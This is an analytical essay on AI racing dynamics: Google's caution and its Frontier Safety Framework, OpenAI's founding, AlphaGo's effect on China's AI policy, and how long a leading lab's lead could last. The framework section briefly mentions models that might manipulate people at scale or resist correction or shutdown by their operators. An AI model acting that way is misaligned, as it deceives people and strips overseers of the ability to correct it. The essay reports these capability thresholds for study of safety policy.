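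DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. This could slow other developers, as keeping the Chinchilla research private might have done in 2022. But the new limits were mainly meant to protect Google's competitive position, whereas the worry about Chinchilla had been misuse. They also keep useful results from independent safety researchers.

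### The Frontier Safety Framework

After ChatGPT, Google was less careful about releases but wrote much more detailed safety rules. It published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm unless Google adds protections. They cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Google tests its models regularly and sets its warning levels low enough to leave time to prepare. If a model reaches a critical level, Google is supposed to guard it more closely against theft and show that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it.

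A third version, from September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate large numbers of people into changing their beliefs or behaviour. It also dealt with models that might resist being corrected or shut down by their operators. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended the safety review to large-scale use inside Google. This last rule is the most relevant to when AGI arrives, because it covers models the public never sees.

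In the February 2025 version of the framework, however, Google warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition follows from Hassabis's view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

Competition may even have helped to produce the framework. Anthropic published a similar policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so Google was responding to its competitors in safety as well as in products. A single leader would have had nobody to copy and less fear of looking careless by comparison. But the models of 2024 were also far more capable than Sparrow, which would have given any developer more to test for, and it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

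### Google in front again

Google regained the lead in late 2025, when its Gemini 3 model outperformed every rival. This time OpenAI declared a code red. Google did not use its lead to slow down. In the Fortune interview, published the following February, Hassabis talked about keeping up the momentum and getting each advance into products as quickly as possible.

This counts against a simple version of Hinton's claim, in which being ahead is enough to make Google careful. But Google's lead was small. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google had the smartest model "for a brief moment". A lab that would lose first place by pausing for a few months is in a different position from one that is years ahead, as Google seemed to be before ChatGPT. Google's executives had also learned in 2022 how quickly a lead could disappear.

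By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June launch date and then another in July. DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google for neglecting the model's programming skills, and one said the company had been too busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Google said the model was in testing and acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding. Neither explanation attributed the delays to extra safety work, which would have been a good sign of caution. The company had also released three smaller models in the meantime, which also suggests it had not decided to slow down.

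One engineer, who had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time, said that people pushed themselves hard "because it is a race". Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and that many of its researchers were excited about their work. One account doesn't show how common such hours were. If they were common, tired staff with a deadline would be more likely to miss a fault in a model, even with every formal test still in place.

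When Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair on 5 August 2026, Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development and daily operations. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis told staff he wanted time to think about the larger questions because it was critical to get the next steps right. He may influence those steps more as an adviser than he did as a busy manager. But he no longer decides day to day when a Gemini model is ready, so his preference for caution now has less effect on releases. Google has since released Gemini 4, which put it back among the leading developers, and Kavukcuoglu was still in charge in late November.

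Jeff Dean left Google on the same day to help found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. He told The New York Times that working outside a public company would give his team room to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Dean had defended Google's slow approach in 2022, so his remark supports the idea that shareholders limited how long Google could maintain that approach. But Discovery Loop aims to speed up research, including machine learning research, so the remark doesn't show that he wanted AI to develop slowly.

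### Two inferences from the same facts

Google kept its chatbots private for years, then relaxed its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success. Some people conclude that Google would have stayed cautious without competition. Others conclude that it was never firmly committed to caution, because Google abandoned caution the first time it threatened the company's business.

The two conclusions are compatible. Suppose Google holds back a chatbot as long as

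*H* > *P* + *L*

where *H* is the harm it expects from a release, including harm to its reputation, *P* is the profit it gives up by waiting, and *L* is what it would lose to a rival by waiting. In an invented example, *H* is $5 billion, *P* begins at $1 billion and grows by 50% a year as models improve, and *L* is zero because there is no rival. Google then waits about four years, until *P* reaches $5.1 billion. If a rival appears in the first year and *L* jumps to $20 billion, Google releases its chatbot immediately, though it cares about the harm exactly as much as before.

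Google may therefore have been cautious even though it gave in to competition, but its caution had a limit. In the example, an observer could conclude only that Google valued avoiding the harm at less than $21 billion, since a company that valued it at $30 billion would have held back despite the rival. Restraint can also end without any competitor if the product becomes more profitable.

If the first inference is the more important one, then without OpenAI, Google would have kept its chatbots private for several more years. DeepMind could have used that time to extend Sparrow's rules, reduce its biases and consult more of the people it might affect. Better testing would also have lowered *H*, so Google might eventually have released a chatbot because it had become safer. The benefit would have been smaller if Google was mainly protecting its search advertising, since it could have kept LaMDA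 private for years without improving it.

On the second inference, when Google first came under serious pressure matters more than whether that pressure came from OpenAI. Another start-up could have launched a chatbot, or investors could have demanded new income after a bad year for search. Google also dropped its limits on weapons work, partly for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. People who rely on this kind of caution need to know how long the leader would have been free from such pressure. The caution is likely to weaken as AGI gets closer and the leader has more to lose by waiting.

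The speed of Google's response in 2022 supports the second inference about the company. Executives with a firm rule against releasing unreliable chatbots would probably have argued about it for more than a few weeks. The response is weaker evidence about Hassabis, who did not run Google's products at the time and was publicly urging restraint in January 2023. But he agreed to lead the merged group three months later, and in 2026 he listed its faster releases among the achievements he was proud of. If he had kept sole control of a DeepMind without rivals, he might well have been more patient than Google was. He would still have needed Google's money, and Google had been patient only while waiting did little harm to its business.

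## Could DeepMind have remained the only leader?

Hassabis could have gone slowly only while nobody else was close behind, however patient he might have been. DeepMind itself helped competitors get closer, because its success alarmed people rich enough to fund a rival, it published its methods, and its researchers took their knowledge to other companies. Its owner also had a second AI laboratory, which was better at language.

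### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

Mallaby's account of OpenAI's origin begins with Musk's failure to buy DeepMind. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, he writes that Musk was still bitter a year later and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. In August 2015 Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the ethics board meeting at SpaceX. According to Mallaby, they then used this information to "double-cross" Hassabis.

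The dates suggest that the meeting did not prompt OpenAI's founding. Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against the company show that Altman wrote to him on 25 May 2015, almost three months earlier, that people were almost certain to develop AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he sent Musk an outline for a laboratory. Musk was probably already considering a competitor when he welcomed DeepMind's founders to SpaceX. That makes his conduct look worse, but it also means that what he learned there could at most have sped up his plans.

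Musk gave a different explanation when his lawsuit came to trial in April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page once called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Aaj News) reports that Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit.

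It isn't clear when this quarrel took place. Musk's testimony puts it in 2015, and The New York Times puts it at a birthday party in July of that year, which would be after Altman's first email. Isaacson's biography puts it at a party in 2013. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel could also explain why Musk tried to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind.

Musk had a reason to emphasise his fears for humanity, since he was accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Roytburg reports that when the founders discussed a profit-making arm in 2017, Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control. This fits Mallaby's portrait of him quite well. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did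 not have to decide why Musk had wanted a rival to Google.

Both versions describe OpenAI as a reaction to DeepMind and its owner, Google. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fear of Hassabis recurs in the emails and messages released for the trial. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes one saying the world has little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". OpenAI probably had the opposite effect. In July 2026 Musk told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. He now thinks it unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

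Google's secrecy probably made it harder for DeepMind to remain the only leader. If the reported agreement to hand control of AGI to an ethics board was real, it addressed part of Altman's objection to Google. But neither Google nor DeepMind told the public about it, so it could not reassure the engineers and donors OpenAI was trying to recruit. Musk sat on the board and may have known more, but the board's meeting had not reassured him.

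DeepMind could hardly have avoided competition by choosing another buyer. If Hassabis had sold to Musk, Google would still have had Google Brain, Sutskever and far more computing power than Musk could offer. Facebook had also wanted to buy DeepMind and was building its own AI laboratory. Any sale would have left at least one rich, disappointed bidder who believed AI was important.

Mallaby sees the same pattern in later companies. He calls it "a competitive safety thing" in an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety, Musk and Altman meant OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and a group who thought OpenAI was not safe enough left to start Anthropic. Anyone who warns that AGI could destroy humanity, then sets out to build it, gives people who distrust him a reason to build it first. Without OpenAI,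 such people would still have existed, and they would have had more to fear as DeepMind got closer to AGI.

### Did AlphaGo start China's AI programme?

DeepMind wanted as many people as possible to see AlphaGo. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind brought all the media it could find to the 2016 match against Lee Sedol and put up a $1 million prize. In May 2017, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. On 20 July that year, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

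Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, made the connection famous in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked Americans into a space race. He wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched the match against Lee Sedol, and that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat.

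Some direct evidence supports this story. When the plan appeared, Paul Mozur of The New York Times spoke to two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Both said that Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 had a profound effect on the country's politicians. They were in a position to know, though advisers who wanted money for AI research also had a reason to stress the match's importance.

The Wuzhen match probably had little to do with the national strategy, despite the close timing. The plan is dated 8 July, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game, and ministries usually need longer than that to agree on a national strategy. The authorities had also stopped Chinese broadcasters from showing the match live, which seems unlikely if they wanted to use it to start a national campaign.

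China's government was interested in AI before AlphaGo played its first match against a professional. The Internet Plus policy listed AI as a priority in July 2015, and a three-year AI plan followed in May 2016. That October, the White House published reports on AI, which gave Chinese officials another reason to act. AlphaGo probably made China's 2017 AI plan more ambitious and perhaps brought it forward, but China would very likely have had a national AI policy by the end of the decade even without AlphaGo.

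China's best-known challenger, DeepSeek, grew out of a private trading firm rather than the plan. Its strong, cheap model surprised American companies in early 2025. The company's founders benefited from China's supply of well-trained engineers, which government policy contributed to, but they also built on years of published research from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI.

### How DeepMind's methods and staff spread

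DeepMind published enough about its best systems for others to copy them. In May 2018, about six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Facebook released a free program that used the same method and had beaten four leading Go professionals without losing a game. AlphaFold's lead was not much longer. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington heard DeepMind outline the system at the end of 2020, and by the following summer it had built RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate.

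DeepMind even helped invent a method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In 2017 researchers from the two laboratories, including Legg, wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They trained a preference model like the one DeepMind later used for Sparrow, but people compared short video clips of simulated robots and game players instead of written replies. This was safety research on goals that nobody can write down as a score, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell.

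DeepMind could have shared less of its research, but it would then have struggled more to recruit. Academic scientists build their careers on publications, and many would not have joined a laboratory that kept their best work secret. Secrecy would have alarmed people such as Musk even more.

Researchers also took with them knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed.

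| Researcher | Work at DeepMind | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | co-founder | co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, joined Microsoft in 2024 |
| Jan Leike | learning from human preferences | OpenAI in 2021, Anthropic in 2024 |
| Arthur Mensch | Chinchilla | co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023 |
| David Silver | AlphaGo and AlphaZero | founded his own company, with backing from the investment firm Sequoia |
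| John Jumper | AlphaFold | Anthropic in June 2026 |

Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis and Baker. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic recently. In the same week as Jumper's departure, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a great deal of money, because they were frustrated at being behind, and because some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public.

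These reasons all depend on DeepMind having strong competitors, so the departures of 2026 are weak evidence about a world in which it was far ahead. Researchers have less reason to leave a single leader, which can offer them the best computers and the most interesting problems, but some will still go. Suleyman left Google before ChatGPT appeared, and Silver wanted a company of his own. Once investors believe in AI, a famous researcher can quickly raise the money for a new laboratory.

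DeepMind has tried to slow the loss of knowledge to rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was enforcing noncompete agreements that barred some departing staff in Britain from working for a competitor for up to a year. This might extend a lead by some months. Google could not do the same in California, where such agreements are void.

### A rival in the same company

DeepMind was ahead in reinforcement learning, but it arguably did not lead the whole field even before OpenAI overtook it. Researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google invented the transformer in 2017 and built the early chatbots. Mallaby says Brain and DeepMind had competed, did not like each other and worked eight time zones apart. Before the 2023 merger, Hassabis had no authority over Brain and could not have told it to slow down.

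Without OpenAI, Brain would probably have been stronger. Sutskever might have stayed, and so might Dario Amodei, who worked at Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic. Both came to believe strongly in training larger models. A version of GPT-3 built at Brain would have kept the lead inside Google, and Pichai could have forced Brain and DeepMind to work together at a measured pace. But he would have set that pace, and he was thinking about search.

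Google Brain could not keep its knowledge inside Google either. It published the transformer, and all eight inventors eventually left (Shazeer twice), most of them to found start-ups.

### How much caution a lead can buy

A developer that wants to stay ahead can't delay development for safety by more than the length of its lead. Suppose a leader finishes a powerful system on 1 January, 12 months before its nearest rival could build an equal one, then pauses development for 18 months of extra tests. The rival reaches the same level the following January and keeps developing without doing those tests. When the leader finishes testing that July, it is six months behind, and whether AGI arrives safely depends on the rival.

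The leader can do better if it keeps working during the tests, and worse if the rival speeds up. Let *L* be the lead in months at the rival's usual pace. If the rival now works at *q* times that pace and the leader at *r* times, the rival catches up after

*L* ÷ (*q* − *r*)

months, provided that *q* is greater than *r*. For a 12-month lead and 18 months of tests, this gives:

| Leader's pace during the tests | Rival's pace | Rival catches up after | Position after 18 months |
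|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | usual | 12 months | 6 months behind |
| half | usual | 24 months | 3 months ahead |
| stopped | 1.5 times usual | 8 months | 15 months behind |
| half | 1.5 times usual | 12 months | 6 months behind |

A rival might speed up by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or finding new investors who have seen what the leader can do, and DeepMind's rivals did all three.

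How much a laboratory loses by being cautious depends on the kind of caution. A laboratory that only delays a product can keep developing the next model, so *r* stays close to 1 and it loses customers and income more than technical ground. It would lose much more in the slow final stage that Hassabis describes, because *r* would sometimes be close to zero.

He has said that this could have taken an extra ten or even twenty years. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with closed ones. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Ten to twenty years is 40 to 80 times as long as that gap. The leading closed models are even closer to each other. Mallaby calls them "super close" and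 expects a different one to be best every three months or so. Developers also have unreleased models, so the real gap between the most advanced models and the rest may be somewhat larger, but not by years.

A ten-year lead in 2026 would mean the nearest rival was using technology from 2016, before the transformer existed. Hassabis could have had such a lead only if Google had kept the transformer secret and nobody else had thought of anything similar.

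### Would the gaps have been wider without OpenAI?

OpenAI helped create the conditions that produced today's gaps between developers. ChatGPT showed investors that they could make money from language models, and they have since funded dozens of competitors. Anthropic's founders learned to train large models at OpenAI. Developers of smaller models can also train them on the answers of public chatbots, which they could not do if the leader kept its systems private. With less money, fewer trained people and no public chatbots to copy, DeepMind's competitors would have been further behind.

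DeepMind's rivals would also have moved more slowly, so the same technical gap would have lasted longer. If they had worked at a quarter of their present pace, a three-month lead would have lasted a year. DeepMind could then have paused for a year, but that is only a tenth of the shorter delay Hassabis had in mind.

DeepMind's past leads may be a better guide, because OpenAI had little to do with some of them. Facebook needed about six months to reproduce AlphaGo Zero's method, and Baker's group needed about seven to come close to AlphaFold. In both cases, others caught up quickly once they knew that the result was possible and roughly how DeepMind had achieved it. DeepMind itself finished training Gopher about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

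These cases may understate how long a lead in AGI would last. Go programs and protein models were cheap enough for one company or even a university to build, and DeepMind had explained how it built its own. If it had kept quiet and spent billions of dollars on a huge system, perhaps only Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon could have followed, and they might have needed several years to decide it was worth the money. A lead of two or three years seems possible in a world without OpenAI, but a ten-year lead would have required every other rich company to stay uninterested in such a valuable technology as DeepMind got close to building it.

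Hassabis's extra decade would therefore have had to come mostly from an agreement. In his CERN plan, the best scientists work together, so they don't have to compete. But governments or companies would have had to join the agreement and stay in it, and DeepMind could not have brought that about just by being good at research.

### Was there a cooperation to break?

Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable and that Hassabis's single project was never really possible. The LessWrong *Book review* finds this unconvincing because much of Mallaby's own evidence has Musk and Altman starting the race for personal reasons unrelated to China. It also argues that people use China as an excuse for a competition they already want, since other countries reached agreements on nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than America and China are today.

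Musk's motives may well have been personal, but anyone with enough money and a grievance could have challenged DeepMind. Even if these two men had behaved better, the race would have been avoided only if everyone else who might have started a laboratory over the next ten or fifteen years had also held back. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the main treaties came after several countries already had the bomb, and they limited that race rather than leaving the technology to one careful team.

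Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, takes the opposite view. He helped DeepMind at the start by introducing Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book review*. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. He thought nothing else OpenAI's founders had done with their lives mattered much by comparison.

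Readers of LessWrong debated his remarks in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One reader, who largely agreed with him, argued that OpenAI had made it much harder to agree on going slowly near the end by creating a second leading AGI laboratory. The reader added that OpenAI had encouraged researchers to share their work openly and had published the methods behind GPT-3, which drew in new companies and investors. The reader also conceded that other laboratories would plausibly have appeared anyway, and that OpenAI had mainly sped this up.

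OpenAI's openness has drawn criticism since its founding. Musk said at the launch that he wanted AI to be widespread. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open?* responded with a story in which atomic bombs are as easy to build as a Model T car. To stop any one country from monopolising them, the elite mail instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. OpenAI later became much more secretive, but others had already learned from its early papers.

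Other readers doubted that there had been much cooperation to lose. One asked whether OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 was really a different kind of escalation from DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo. Another suggested that OpenAI may have helped by building GPT-3 early. DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had discovered the power of large language models later, it could have scaled them up faster, leaving less time between the first warning and AGI. A third argued that publishing gives developers less reason to rush because they can see how far along their competitors are, which is also why arms control treaties depend on inspections.

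The early cooperation was real but limited. DeepMind's founders and Musk signed an open letter on AI safety in January 2015 and sat on the same ethics board that summer. Neither the letter nor the board obliged anyone to share results or stop work, and in the months between them Altman was already proposing a rival to Google. Some cooperation continued after OpenAI's launch. The two labs wrote a joint paper on human preferences, and Hoffman, who had helped fund OpenAI, later pledged $1 billion for DeepMind's independence.

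Yudkowsky's case is stronger if he means that OpenAI ended DeepMind's lead a few years early than if he means that it destroyed a lasting monopoly. A few more years with one clear leader could have been valuable, since safety researchers might have used them well and governments would have had fewer companies to deal with. But DeepMind would still have needed Google's consent to go slowly, and would have had to persuade other wealthy backers like Musk not to start their own laboratories.
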